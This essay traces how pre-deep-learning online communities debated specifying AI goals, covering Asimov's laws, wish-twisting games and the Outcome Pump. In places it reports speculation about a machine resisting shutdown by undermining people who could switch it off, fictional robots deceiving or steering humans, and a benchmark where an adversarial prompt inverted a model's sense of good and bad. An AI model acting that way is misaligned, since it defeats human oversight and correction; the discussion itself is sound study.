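# How lay online communities reasoned about AI goals before deep learning

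## The communities, the period and the question they argued about

Goal specification means stating what a machine should aim for, whether in rules, ordinary words, code or training signals. From the early 1990s to about 2014, people argued about it on newsgroups, mailing lists, gaming forums, fiction sites and question-and-answer sites. Some were professional scientists, while others came to the subject through programming or science fiction. They wanted to know what would happen if a very capable machine did exactly what it was told, and whether any instruction was safe to give.

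Over five days in September 1998, members of the Extropians mailing list, an email group for enthusiasts of radical technology, argued about a rule for building artificial intelligence (AI). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young programmer, had included the rule in a published AI design: "Never allow arbitrary, illogical, or untruthful goals to enter the AI." The Australian science-fiction writer Damien Broderick opened the thread, *AI Prime Directive*, by calling the rule "really silly" (Broderick, 1998). His reason, given two days later, was that nobody can know in advance what another mind, or the same mind in other circumstances, will count as arbitrary or illogical.

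Another member, Michael Lorrey, then proposed his own rule, that the AI should work out which choices best served its long-term rational self-interest. He said it would discover that these choices were also the least harmful to others. Yudkowsky (1998) replied that this was "exactly wrong". He thought an AI should have no basic rules at all, not even a rule to serve the truth. Lorrey (1998) objected that it "must have at least ONE primary goal", since otherwise its makers would have built the electronic equivalent of a trust-fund baby. Yudkowsky answered that this might be so, but that the programmer did not have to force that goal on it.

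The next day Rob Harris, who posted from the address of Bournemouth's local council in England, asked why people were worried. He argued that a machine wants only what someone programs it to want, so it would be safe if programmers left out "take over the world". Yudkowsky (1998) agreed enthusiastically, but added that if every choice a machine makes requires a goal, a machine without goals does nothing and does not even think. It therefore needs at least one goal from the start. Yudkowsky wanted this to be a goal that the machine could have reached by its own reasoning and could later reconsider. He admitted that inventing one was hard, because any goal simple enough to put in easily would almost certainly be arbitrary.

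That is a large concession to Lorrey. If a machine has to start with some goal, somebody has to choose that goal or the process that produces it, so telling the machine nothing is no longer an option. Posters in all these places were asking what goal to give a powerful machine, though they seldom put the question so directly.

The question was older than these communities. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's research institute and posted as lukeprog, traced its history in a timeline. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) notes that the statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1959 that the important thing would be to give such machines the aim of serving human beings. The online venues added many people who were willing to propose an aim and have strangers criticize it by the next morning.

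### Where they argued

Usenet, a worldwide system of public discussion groups, dates from 1980 and is the oldest of the venues. Its early users mostly reached it through universities and technical employers. In August 1989 a poster at the University of Waterloo asked the group comp.ai for a good definition of AI, complaining that the books glossed over it. Sloman (1989), an AI researcher at the University of Sussex, replied at length. Fans used Usenet too. In *An interesting poser?*, Humphrey (1993), writing from a NASA address, passed on her husband's puzzle about Isaac Asimov's Three Laws, fictional rules that a robot must not harm humans, must obey them and must preserve itself, in that order of priority. The puzzle was whether a robot could get round the laws by firing at an empty space that a person was about to enter.

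The subject also came up in groups devoted to other topics. In January 1999 someone asked comp.lang.ada, a group for users of the programming language Ada, whether military software broke Asimov's laws. Condic (1999), an engineer in the military-engines division of Pratt & Whitney, joked that you can lead a computer to data but you can't make it think. Another regular called the thread a successful troll and asked everyone to move the discussion elsewhere.

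The Extropians mailing list began in 1991 and belonged to the Extropy Institute. The institute's president, the philosopher Max More, advertised the list as open to everyone who shared its goals, "not just professional scientists, technologists, philosophers, and artists" (More, 1997, *Extropy Institute information*). Those goals included longer lives, higher intelligence and less government. The British press focused on the politics and the hope of immortality. *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995) described libertarians who wanted to privatise the oceans and the air. A later post, *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, repeats a list of notable members that includes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

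Yudkowsky grew dissatisfied with the Extropians' list. According to Yudkowsky (1999), members complained that it had too little practical discussion, too many poor posts and nobody with the means to act. He responded by setting up a small list with screened membership for people who wanted to hasten the arrival of superhuman intelligence. Its charter excluded discussion of philosophy, ethics and whether a given future was desirable, and directed anyone interested in those topics back to the Extropians.

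SL4 came next, and the argument about goals was welcome there. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale of how startling an idea about the future is. Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first message to 6 February 2000. LessWrong's history page gives the date as "around 2001", which must be too late, because Greg A (2000), the chief executive of a small software firm, was answering another member's message to the list from March 2000. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described SL4 as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, where advanced topics were preferred to going over the basics.

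Two other kinds of venue had wider and less committed audiences. Slashdot, a technology news site with long comment threads, opened in 1997 and drew programmers and system administrators. It also led readers to the specialist lists. In the memoir *my recollection of how this all got started*, a member who joined the Extropians list in the late 1990s guesses that they found it through a Slashdot link. Role-playing forums, busy throughout the 2000s, drew players of games such as *Dungeons & Dragons*. These players had no particular interest in AI, but they had years of practice at wording a magical wish so that a hostile referee could not twist it, which is much like specifying a goal for an AI.

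In November 2006 Hanson and Yudkowsky became the principal writers of Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in human reasoning. Commenters there discussed the old question in a new vocabulary. In one thread, *the dreaded Maximum Fun Device*, a commenter suggested that an AI might emulate human brains to obtain a complete list of human values, and another dismissed the idea that a machine could be "value-free". In February 2009 Yudkowsky used the same material to start LessWrong, a community site where any registered member could post. It was most active between 2011 and 2013. Dai (2010), in *everything-list and the Singularity*, invited the members of another mailing list to join and warned them that they would be expected to have a good grasp of probability theory and the psychology of bias before starting an argument.

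The last venue is Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites on many subjects. It grew out of Stack Overflow, where programmers had answered one another's questions since 2008. Users vote answers up or down, so the scores in a thread are a rough record of which proposals readers liked.

### What they meant by "AI"

Most of these people pictured a program that a person had written line by line. Expert systems were the standard commercial example. Programmers interviewed a specialist, turned what they learned into if-then rules, and had the computer apply the rules to new cases. The standard public example was Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of positions and scoring them with a formula its engineers had built. In the 2010s, the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from Yudkowsky's institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence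 Research Institute (MIRI), still cited expert systems, Deep Blue and Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, as evidence of progress, but added that computers remained far short of human intelligence.

Programs like these made it natural to think of a goal as something typed in. Harris (1999) returned to the Extropians list a year after the first exchange, claiming to have made the same point "a million times", and insisted that a builder has to tell a system what to do, and that no system starts out doing everything and then needs restraining. Even a program that evolved would need someone to specify by hand what counted as success. Programmers also knew from daily experience how badly this could go. In the Ada thread, Tom Moran remarked that people in computing had plenty of practice with the difference between following an order literally and doing what the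 person wanted. In *The Age of Robots*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1993) had already described personal computers as "literal-minded slaves" that acted for their owners in the world of data, and said robots might soon do the same in the physical world.

Some posters saw a difficulty with the idea that a programmer could simply type in an AI's goals. "Harm" and "human being" lack the single fixed meaning that "and" has in a computer language. In an Extropian thread about Asimov, Tymes (2004) pointed out that English keeps shifting, so a programmer could translate an English rule into machine code only "as a snapshot" of what the words meant at the time.

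Posters with more mathematics avoided words and spoke of a *utility function*. This is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that the machine is to prefer. When the machine cannot be sure what an action will lead to, it multiplies the number for each outcome by the probability of that outcome and adds up the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is an action, o an outcome, P(o | a) the probability of the outcome if the machine takes the action, U(o) the number attached to the outcome, and EU(a) the expected utility of the action. The machine takes the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose a chess program counts a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. A risky move with a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 40 per cent chance of losing has an expected utility of 0.6. A move that forces a draw has an expected utility of 0.5,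 so the program makes the risky move. The calculation works the same way whatever the numbers stand for, and much of the later argument depends on that fact.

*Reinforcement learning* was the main alternative. The program tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards the actions that have brought more of it. A person has to decide what earns the reward, but doesn't have to write down how to do the task. Learning this way is hard because rewards come late. A chess program may lose because of a blunder thirty moves earlier, and it has to work out which move caused the loss. This is called the temporal credit assignment problem. Hibbard (2002), a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, argued on SL4 that a program could solve it only by building a simulation of the world, and that planning towards goals would then emerge from the learning. If Hibbard was right, the two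 pictures were more alike than they seemed. In both, a person chose the target before the machine started, and the posters worried about that choice.

### Where the period ends, and who counts as lay

Deep learning weakened this picture. Its practitioners supply a large network with examples, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers step by step until its outputs fit. No one writes the resulting behaviour. The method took off in research in 2012, when a network from the University of Toronto won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin. But in late 2014, users of Worldbuilding, a Stack Exchange site for people who invent fictional settings, were still proposing goals for a superintelligence as though someone would type them in. Threads of that date therefore belong to the period. The period ended as people changed how they imagined a machine acquiring its aims, so it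 has no exact end date.

"Lay discussion" here means argument in open online venues rather than research publications, whoever takes part. It includes Hibbard's emails to SL4 and Sloman's Usenet posts, but not Hibbard's book on the same subject or Sloman's academic papers. Classifying posters by credentials would be harder, since many gave no profession, and it would separate people who took part in the same conversation. In one week, for example, a council employee and an associate of a university English department were arguing with the same programmer. Because the definition includes professionals, when a thread anticipated a later technical result, the insight may have come from a working scientist, and in that case it would be wrong to credit the untrained public.

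### What the archives can support

Much of the early record is lost. The Extropians list was at first open only to paying members, who could not copy messages to outsiders, and nobody kept a public archive. When another member explained this in 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. It is also unclear when the surviving record begins. Muehlhauser said that everything before 1998 was private, but Wei Dai, a programmer and long-standing member who put a copy of the archive online, found posts from 1996 and 1997 in it, and Muehlhauser conceded that he had probably got the year wrong. According to a commenter on *an interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, there is a gap of about a year and a half between the end of that archive and the start of its successor. A rare record from the private years, a traffic report, survives only because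 Wilson (1994) forwarded it to a different list in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*. It shows 24 messages from 21 people during a stretch of late May and early June, which Wilson thought unusually quiet.

The dates on messages can also be wrong. In *Extropians By Subject*, an index to 1,633 messages from around August 2000, the time stamps run from July 1996 to February 2036 because the software used whatever time the sender's computer reported. In the 1998 thread, Yudkowsky's reply to Broderick's opening message is stamped two hours earlier than the message itself. Small errors like these rarely matter, but they make it impossible to establish who said something first when the posts are hours apart. Whole months of messages are also lost, so the earliest surviving statement of an idea shows only that the idea existed by then.

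The people who posted chose to be there, and most wrote in English, so they were not representative of the public. One reader commenting on *a double feature on the extropians*, an essay on the group, laments having been the right age to join but lacking the English, and having had no regular internet access until 2004. People who read but never posted left no trace, so the archives cannot show how common an opinion was, even among members.

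The main difficulty in counting opinions is that the same people took part in several communities. Yudkowsky argued on the Extropians list, founded SL4, co-wrote Overcoming Bias and started LessWrong. The SL4 and Extropy Institute chat rooms ran on the same machine, and SL4's organisers described "considerable overlap" between their regulars. An argument that appears in all four places may therefore come from one person. Agreement between LessWrong and a *Dungeons & Dragons* forum is better evidence that people reached an idea separately, though a reader of one may have carried it to the other.

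## Built-in laws: the argument over Asimov's rules

The best-known answer to the question of what to tell a machine came from magazine fiction. Isaac Asimov and his editor, John W. Campbell, worked out the Three Laws of Robotics in 1940, and Asimov first printed them in the short story "Runaround" in 1942. In order of priority, they are:

1. A robot must not injure a person, or stand by while a person comes to harm.
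2. A robot must do what people tell it, unless that would break the First Law.
3. A robot must keep itself in existence, unless that would break either of the laws above.

In the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), Asimov added a Zeroth Law, which a robot works out for itself. It extends the First Law from individual people to humanity as a whole and outranks the other three, so a robot may injure someone if humanity's safety depends on it.

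Asimov had tired of stories in which robots destroy their makers. He thought of a robot as a manufactured product, and in a 1980 essay quoted in *Asimov's Robots Live On Twenty Years After His Death* (Brown, 2012), he wrote that engineers should hold it to safety standards like any other machine. The laws were his version of those standards. They became so familiar that the defence analyst Singer (2009) complained in *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong* that people discussing robots and ethics "always seem to bring up" the subject.

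### How the laws were supposed to work

Roger Clarke, an Australian information-systems consultant, gives the fullest account of the mechanism in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993), where he reads the stories as a thought experiment about an engineering design. In the stories, manufacturers build the laws into the hardware of a robot's "positronic brain", beneath anything the robot later learns or hears. The robot can't weigh whether to comply, because the thought of breaking a law should never occur to it.

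To apply the laws, the robot first predicts what each possible action would lead to, including doing nothing. It discards any action that would leave a person hurt, then any that disobeys an order. From the rest it picks one that keeps itself intact, so a lower law matters only when the higher ones leave a choice open.

"Runaround" shows the procedure going wrong. Two men on Mercury send an expensive robot to fetch selenium from a pool, and something near the pool could destroy the robot. Under strict priority, the robot should walk in, because it sees nobody in danger and an order outranks self-preservation, but it circles the pool instead.

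The robot circles the pool because Asimov gave each law a strength as well as a rank. The men gave the order casually, which weakened the Second Law's pull, and the makers had strengthened the Third Law to protect a costly machine. As an invented example, suppose the order pulls the robot forward with a strength of 2, and the danger pushes it back with a strength of 20 divided by its distance from the pool in metres. At 20 metres the push is 1, so the robot advances, and at 5 metres the push is 4, so it retreats. The two are equal at 10 metres on every side of the pool, so the robot keeps circling at that distance. One of the men finally breaks the loop by walking into danger. This triggers the First Law, which is strong enough to override the other two, and the robot comes to save him.

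Strict priority would have prevented the circling, but Clarke's discussion of judgement gives a reason to build the laws with adjustable strengths. Almost anything a robot does carries some risk to somebody, and a robot that treated every such risk as a breach of the First Law could hardly move. In Asimov's first robot story, a robot snatches a child from the path of a tractor and knocks the breath out of her, which it has to be able to count as the smaller harm. But a robot that can trade one harm or one law against another can also get stuck when the two balance. Clarke suggested having a deadlocked robot choose arbitrarily, or move a little and evaluate the situation again. That would stop the circling, but the robot would still have to estimate how likely and how serious each harm was, and the laws include no method for doing so.

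### Undefined words

Posters mostly attacked the wording of the laws. In a comp.lang.ada thread in January 1999, Tom Moran observed that a thrown stone, the simplest robot he could think of, could certainly break the First Law. He then considered PageMaker, a page-layout program, which someone might use to make a recruiting poster that might eventually get somebody hurt. Moran was joking, and said he was being generous with words like "cause". But a machine that must prevent harm needs a limit on how far along a chain of causes to look, and Asimov's wording doesn't set one.

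The extropy-chat list, successor to the Extropians list, took up the same problem in May 2004. Mike Lorrey, who had argued with Yudkowsky about primary goals six years before, suggested that a sufficiently advanced AI might decide it was no longer a robot but a god, and that the laws therefore no longer applied to it. Tymes thought this could easily be fixed by beginning the law "This unit will not harm a human being", which would bind the machine whatever it called itself. He thought this wording would also cover any robots the machine built, since harm they did would be indirect harm by their maker. He added in brackets that the definitions of "harm" and "human being" were still missing. His wording avoids the need to define "robot" because a machine can refer to itself without a definition, but no similar change removes the need to define the other two terms.

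Someone could also tamper with the definition of "human". Two months later, when the film *I, Robot* opened, Slashdot ran tyleremerson and Carr's *I, Robot Hits the Theaters* (2004), which drew 639 comments. One commenter imagined somebody persuading a robot that the victim was "not really human (think Aryan mentality)". Clarke had found the same danger in Asimov, where a designer could define humans by skin colour or accent and the First Law would then protect only people who fit that definition.

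On the community weblog MetaFilter, in *Et tu, C3PO?* (2004), a user called aeschenkarnos doubted that anyone could define either word in a way that could be programmed. Another user, seanyboy, replied that no laws were needed, because once a machine could detect that it was hurting someone, its makers would program it to stop or reverse. That makes sense for a factory press, since a sensor can detect a hand in the wrong place. For a general-purpose robot, detecting harm is the hard part, and stopping doesn't satisfy a law that also forbids allowing harm through inaction.

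### The duty to prevent harm

The second half of the First Law, the duty to prevent harm, also worried posters because it could require a robot to act against people for their own protection. Kedas (2004), writing on a science forum after seeing the film, gave the example of air pollution. If people keep polluting and a robot calculates that too many will die, it must intervene. It would ignore an order to stop, because the duty to prevent harm in the First Law overrides the duty to obey in the Second. Kedas wondered about limiting how far ahead the robot could calculate, but thought that this would create new loopholes.

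The Zeroth Law makes the problem worse. Members of the Extropians list discussed it in July 1998, when one of them explained it through a choice between killing one person and letting a hundred die. The original laws would probably leave a robot paralysed, so in this member's version the new law required it to choose the least harm. The reply was that robots had apparently found a loophole that let them derive new laws from the old ones and rank them higher, which the designers probably never intended. Tymes reasoned that a machine might believe its own deactivation would be among the greatest possible harms to humanity. It could then justify striking first at anyone who might switch it off, perhaps by getting that person fired from an influential job rather than by violence.

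On Slashdot, CommieLib argued that smarter robots should be safer, because a robot can only avoid the harm it can imagine. Someone answered that in Asimov's stories the smarter robots are the ones that start worrying about humanity as a whole. I think both are right about part of the First Law. A robot with better foresight is better at avoiding doing damage, but it also sees many more dangers that it has a duty to prevent, and most of them come from people doing what they want.

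Clarke traced how far Asimov himself took this, up to robots that take charge without force by following their laws. In one story, the machines that run the world's economy make deliberate mistakes so that people will still feel needed. In *Robots and Empire*, the robots conclude that choosing between humans is not enough and that they must "shape" humans.

### From English to working code

Programmers on Slashdot doubted that anyone could turn Asimov's rules into reliable software, even if the wording were settled. Cavio pointed out that the industry could not yet prevent buffer overruns, a basic error in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, and asked why anyone expected three very abstract rules to be foolproof. Another commenter, spitzak, worried less about loopholes than about an arithmetic error, arguing that if a bug multiplied the rule against harming humans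 by a negative number, the robot would try to kill as many people as it could.

In the Slashdot discussion, a former employee of an industrial robot company wrote that customers had "a positive talent" for giving orders that would wreck the robot, so in practice the company put self-protection above obedience. Human safety still came first, and the company treated a robot that froze as a less serious bug than one that moved unexpectedly. The engineers achieved these priorities by making the robot predictable, without requiring it to understand harm.

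Yudkowsky had made a more theoretical objection in the 1990s, which Dan Fabulich summarised for the Extropians in an exchange with Finlayson (1999). He argued that a law an AI would not otherwise follow needs code to enforce it, more code to stop the AI from rewriting the enforcement, and still more to stop the AI from ignoring it. Yudkowsky thought these layers would pile up until they contradicted one another or left the AI too stupid to be useful. He also appealed to the halting problem, citing the proof that no program can work out in every case whether another program will ever finish. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the proof only rules out a checker that works on all possible programs. A designer could confine the AI to programs that a checker can handle. That would make the AI less flexible, which is closer to Yudkowsky's point about the layers making it less useful.

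### Builders who leave the laws out

In the Ada thread, Marin Condic asked who would enforce robotic law if he built robots that ignored it and sent them to war against Asimov's. Carl Bauman thought the laws were irrelevant to military equipment, since its purpose is to cause harm. Larry Elmore corrected Condic on one detail, saying that Asimov's robots need not be pacifists and may defend people from other people if they can do so without harming anyone.

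Leaving out half a law can be as bad as leaving out all of it. Clarke cites a story in which robots keep rescuing workers from brief and fairly harmless doses of radiation, so officials obtain robots that have no duty to prevent harm. Such a robot could drop a heavy weight above somebody without this counting as an injury, because it knows it is quick enough to catch the weight. Once the weight is falling, the robot has no duty to catch it.

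Condic's complaint is about manufacturers and governments, so rewording the laws does not answer it. The complaint applies equally to every other goal proposed for a machine, and therefore gives no reason to prefer different instructions to Asimov's.

### The case for the laws

The laws had defenders throughout. Finlayson accepted Yudkowsky's rule against illogical goals but did not think logic would protect anyone. A large AI competing with people for resources might conclude, truthfully and logically, that it would be better off without humans tying up useful steel in their cars. He therefore wanted the preservation of humanity built into a part of the machine that it could not inspect. This is a good reply to the view that a rational AI needs no rules, but it does not solve the problem of enforcing them.

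Others thought the critics had misread the stories. One Slashdot user called the laws "a useful abstraction for talking about ethics" even if nobody could implement them perfectly. Another stressed that the English sentences only approximate what the positronic brain contains, so criticizing their wording proves little. *The 3 Laws of Robotics*, an undated University of Memphis web page, gives a robotics researcher's impression from the books that the laws were nearly perfect and failed only in the most improbable situations. As late as 2014, a Worldbuilding user answered a question about superintelligence by saying that Asimov had settled the matter.

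The trouble with this defence is that the stories aren't evidence of how often the laws would fail. Asimov needed plots, and a robot that worked without trouble wouldn't supply one. Hara Ra (1998) reminded the Extropians that he had invented the laws as a device for creating conflicts, and Asimov himself was relieved that their 61 words always yielded "a new angle". The critics face the same limitation, since a failure invented for a magazine doesn't prove that a real machine would fail that way. Still, a single story is enough to show that a particular wording permits a particular bad outcome.

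### "3 Laws Unsafe"

Yudkowsky's institute, then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, saw the film as a chance to take the argument to a larger audience. In May 2004 its new executive director, Emerson (2004), asked in *The SIAI Voice* for volunteers to write articles, design a website and raise its search ranking before the film's July release. The stated aim was to continue Asimov's own tradition of criticizing the laws. The site, "3 Laws Unsafe", launched when the film opened. Emerson (2004) promised articles, weekly polls, a blog and a reading list in *Singularity Institute Announces "3 Laws Unsafe" Campaign*, and called the constraints in the film "extremely dangerous" as an approach to moral AI.

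*Asimov Laws* (2004), an entry copied from the website Accelerating Future, argues that the laws are too simple and too open to interpretation. It says they also treat the AI as an opponent, on the assumption that making a machine friendly is like coercing a human into friendliness. Words such as "harm", it adds, seem basic to people only because human minds do so much processing to understand them. Brown quotes a 2004 essay by the institute's advocacy director, Michael Anissimov, who warned that it is "not so straightforward" to turn statements into a mind that believes them. A robot that did not know why a law existed might misapply it, or alter it while reprogramming itself.

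The institute's alternative was Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's project of designing an AI that reliably acts for human good because it wants to. In 2004 this was little more than a research programme, and the institute could explain why the laws would fail much better than it could describe what to build instead. In the May bulletin that announced the campaign, it admitted that "a great deal of work" remained on the theory. It was also raising $10,000 towards a subsistence salary for Yudkowsky.

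Boing Boing (2004), a popular weblog, and Slashdot both carried Emerson's notice, and Ontoplankton recommended the site on Physics Forums. On Slashdot, many commenters only wanted to discuss the film, and readers of Asimov objected that he had meant to expose the flaws in the laws all along. One complained that the site glossed over the laws being hard-wired, which would at least make them harder to reprogram. Another user, ooby, argued that a campaign was needed because plenty of people who had never read the stories thought the laws were real.

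### What the professionals thought

Most of these objections were already in print. By January 1994, Clarke had covered ambiguity, deadlock, paternalism and tampering in a magazine for computer professionals, and had concluded that it was "not possible to reliably constrain the behavior of robots" with a set of rules. He also tried to repair the laws by adding rules he found missing when he studied the stories. Under these, a robot may act only while the laws govern it, must do its job, and must not help build lawless robots. His extended set has seven laws, and he expected each addition to create new problems. Nothing in the threads suggests that the posters had read him, but they were working from the same stories, so the agreement is not surprising.

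Researchers who built robots were more dismissive. Maja Mataric of the University of Southern California told the Memphis researcher that robotics textbooks didn't mention the laws, and that real safety software is spread through a system and doesn't divide into a neat hierarchy. Aaron Sloman, who had answered questions about AI on Usenet in 1989, found the laws "pretty silly" and possibly unethical, because he thought a robot as intelligent as a person should live under the same morality. Doug Blank of Bryn Mawr College predicted that a robot able to recognise people, harm and intentions would probably not run on simple rules. He expected that it would follow spoken rules about as well as humans do, and that nobody would know its internal language well enough to wire a law into it.

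In 2009 the computer scientist Robin Murphy and the systems engineer David Woods mentioned the institute's campaign and proposed three replacement laws that moved responsibility from the robot to its owners. According to Brown, the first law requires people who deploy a robot to make sure that it and its operators together meet high standards of safety and ethics, and the others cover whose commands a robot should respond to and how it hands over control while protecting itself. This proposal answers Condic better than anything in the threads because it gives a regulator someone to hold to account, though it helps less with a machine that its owners can't control.

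### The laws as a prompt

A commenter on Slashdot (2019) dismissed the old debate, noting that people now trained AI rather than programming it. Language models have since made it possible to give a machine Asimov's laws in plain English and see how it responds. Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) did this at Google DeepMind in *SciFi-Benchmark*.

The researchers had a language model recall 824 works of science fiction and popular science, pick out moments when a machine made a decision, and write alternative decisions for each. Three people then judged a small part of this material, 264 answers to 51 questions from six works, including "Runaround". The researchers put a set of rules in the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google has since replaced several times, and asked the model whether each answer broke them. The score is the share of the model's verdicts that matched the human ones,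 and the main scores cover only the 189 answers on which the judges fully agreed. In a second, adversarial round, the researchers told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad.

| Rules in the prompt | Normal | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| One line: do what is best for humanity | 91.0% | 44.4% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| Asimov's four laws | 91.0% | 72.5% |
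| Three Laws, amended once by a model | 95.8% | 45.0% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 91.5% | 92.3% |

The decisions that machines made in the original fiction matched human judgement only 21.2 per cent of the time. The improvement from adding Asimov's laws is less certain than it looks, because without rules the model had to judge the vaguer question of whether each answer was desirable. In the normal round, the Three Laws did no better than a single line about humanity, so most of the moral understanding evidently came from the model itself. Asimov's wording did make a difference under attack. Sermanet and colleagues suspect that specific rules help there because checking them depends less on a sense of good and bad. The best set of rules in that round runs to about 309,000 characters, the length of a short novel.

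These are easy cases, three people judged them, and the model was only marking proposed actions, not carrying them out. Even so, the results remove one old objection. Kuffner, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, had asked the Memphis researcher how he was supposed to encode "come to harm" in a digital computer. Nobody has written that definition, but ordinary cases no longer require one because a model learns from text how the words are used.

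The objection about enforcement still holds. Nothing a person says to one of Asimov's robots can override the First Law. Gemini, however, received the laws as text in a prompt, and adding an instruction to swap good and bad cut its correct verdicts under the Three Laws from 172 of 189 to 134.

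## Wishes and genies: the attempt to word a request safely

A wish specifies only one result and leaves the method to whoever grants it, while Asimov's laws had to cover everything a robot might do. Players of fantasy games explored how wishes can go wrong, mostly for fun.

### Twisting wishes for sport

In *Dungeons & Dragons*, a powerful character can cast a spell called Wish. The player words the wish, and the referee, or Dungeon Master, decides what happens. Some referees treat the wording as a contest. In the programmers' thread *The Film Genie offers you three wishes*, a user called El Corazon, who had run games, recalled trying to "outthink the players" while they tried to phrase wishes without side effects. If a player wished for gold, it came from the nearest single source, such as a king or a dragon. A player who asked for skin like a tank's received scales and the body of a lizard.

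*Let's Play "Twist My Wish!"* (Fax Celestis, 2007) made a game of the contest in February 2007 on Giant in the Playground, a forum for role-players. One person posted a wish and the others competed to grant it, often within a minute, in a way the wisher would regret. When Fax Celestis wished never to die, one reply erased the wisher from existence, because someone who was never born cannot die. A player who wanted "the wealth equivalent of 1000 kings" received 250 packs of playing cards, with four kings in each. Another poster gave the same player a vault full of traps that had cost that much to build. A reply to a wish for world peace granted it by having everyone in the world die peacefully.

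The playing cards depend on a second meaning of a word, which more careful wording could exclude. Some twists are harder to prevent because they change what the wisher wants. A player wished for the Tarrasque, an enormous monster, to obey "my every desire", and a poster called Ashes replied that the player's every desire was now to sleep and rampage. Another player wished for a perfectly worded wish that would deliver everything they ever wanted. Blackfox granted it but made the player want only a ton of stinking tuna dropped on their head.

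A precaution could also create a loophole. One player asked for all the genie's powers while "keeping my current mind and mental state", and BCOVertigo granted the wish by freezing the player's mind at that moment.

A poster called Saph declined to twist "I wish to be happy", explaining that twisting was only fun when a player was grabbing power. The thread is good evidence that ordinary sentences have many unwanted readings. But the players were choosing the funniest ones, so it is poor evidence of how often a machine would find them.

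People kept playing the game long after the thread ended. *The Monkey's Paw* (Couldntthinkofaname, 2018) introduced a version based on the short story of that name, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener had already applied to machines. In the story, a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in factory machinery. In another thread, *2002 twist the wish*, somebody asked for a hundred million dollars and limited the size of the money but not its weight. The genie delivered ten billion pennies, which were so heavy that they collapsed into a black hole.

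### The Open-Source Wish Project

The Open-Source Wish Project, on a forum attached to the webcomic *Home on the Strange*, tried to word wishes safely. Its members assumed that a genie would look for the most malicious reading of any request, and hoped that enough people checking a draft could remove every loophole. Open-source programmers find faults in published code the same way, and the project's drafts had version numbers, as software does. The site is now offline, but Yudkowsky quoted part of "Wish For Immortality 1.1" at the head of his essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007).

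The simplest version of the wish is "I wish to live forever". Each clause below closes a loophole in it. The last column lists ways a hostile genie might still get around them, some adapted from the Giant in the Playground game.

| Clause in the wish | What it rules out | What a hostile genie could still try |
|---|---|---|
| Life in places of the wisher's choice | Eternal imprisonment | Leaving nowhere worth choosing |
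| A healthy, uninjured and "apparently normal" version of the current body | Endless decay, or life as a ghost | Making only the appearance normal |
| The wisher's "current mental state" | A living body without the person's memories | Freezing the mind so that it never learns |
| Healing "three sigmas faster than the average" | Injuries that pile up over centuries | Slowing everyone else's healing |
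| No pain or disability for more than ten days in a row or fifteen in a year | Chronic illness | Fifteen days of agony every year |

A sigma is a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people vary. If healing rates follow a bell curve, three sigmas puts the wisher ahead of all but about one person in 740. This wording is exact, but it compares the wisher with other people, so the genie can grant the wish by changing them. Players did this to "I wish to be the luckiest man alive" by making every other man less lucky. Because the wisher is immortal, the limit of fifteen days a year also allows about 41 years of pain in every thousand.

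The drafts read like contracts, and posters on the Straight Dope forum doubted that a contract could make a wish safe. In *Avoiding a monkey's-paw-type wishing scenario*, one recalled a brother-in-law who spent hours writing an "unbreakable" contract for a *Dungeons & Dragons* game. The poster imagined adding "If I feel like it" at the bottom, because the contract never said that a signer couldn't alter it. The poster argued that real contracts depend on a "meeting of minds", so a document signed by someone who intends to deceive is only a trap. The project was also trying to write rules good enough to need no judge. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, James Miller wrote that law students learn in their first year that every clear rule gives a bad result in some cases, which is why judges need discretion.

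### The Outcome Pump

Yudkowsky called the project "futile, except as an illustration of how not to think about genie problems". His November 2007 essay replaces the hostile genie with a machine that has no mind.

The Outcome Pump contains a tiny time machine, which resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If a user connects it to a coin, specifies heads and tosses the coin, it will land heads. The pump cannot violate the laws of physics, and if the user asks for something too unlikely, it breaks down before the outcome occurs.

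The user can also give each outcome its own probability of a reset. Suppose the coin is fair, and the pump resets time with a probability of 99 per cent after heads and 1 per cent after tails. On any one toss, the chance of getting heads without a reset is 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.005. The chance of getting tails without a reset is 0.5 × 0.99, or 0.495. Otherwise time resets and the toss happens again. The user is therefore 99 times as likely to end up with tails as with heads, so even odds have become 99 to 1. For any outcome o, the rule is:

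final chance of o ∝ P(o) × (1 − r(o))

Here P(o) is the chance of the outcome without the pump, r(o) is its reset probability, and ∝ means "is proportional to". A user who wants as much money as possible from a machine that dispenses it might set the reset probability at 99.999999 per cent for $10 and 99.99999 per cent for $100. The $10 outcome then avoids a reset once in a hundred million times and the $100 outcome once in ten million, so the pump makes $100 ten times more likely, relative to $10, than it would be without the pump.

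In the story, you are in a wheelchair outside a burning building, with your elderly mother trapped inside and the pump in your pocket. The pump doesn't understand English, but it can scan its surroundings and match patterns. You hold up a photograph of your mother's head and shoulders, use the scanner to select the rest of her body, and set the reset probability to fall as she gets farther from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her shattered body into the air, rapidly away from where the centre used to be.

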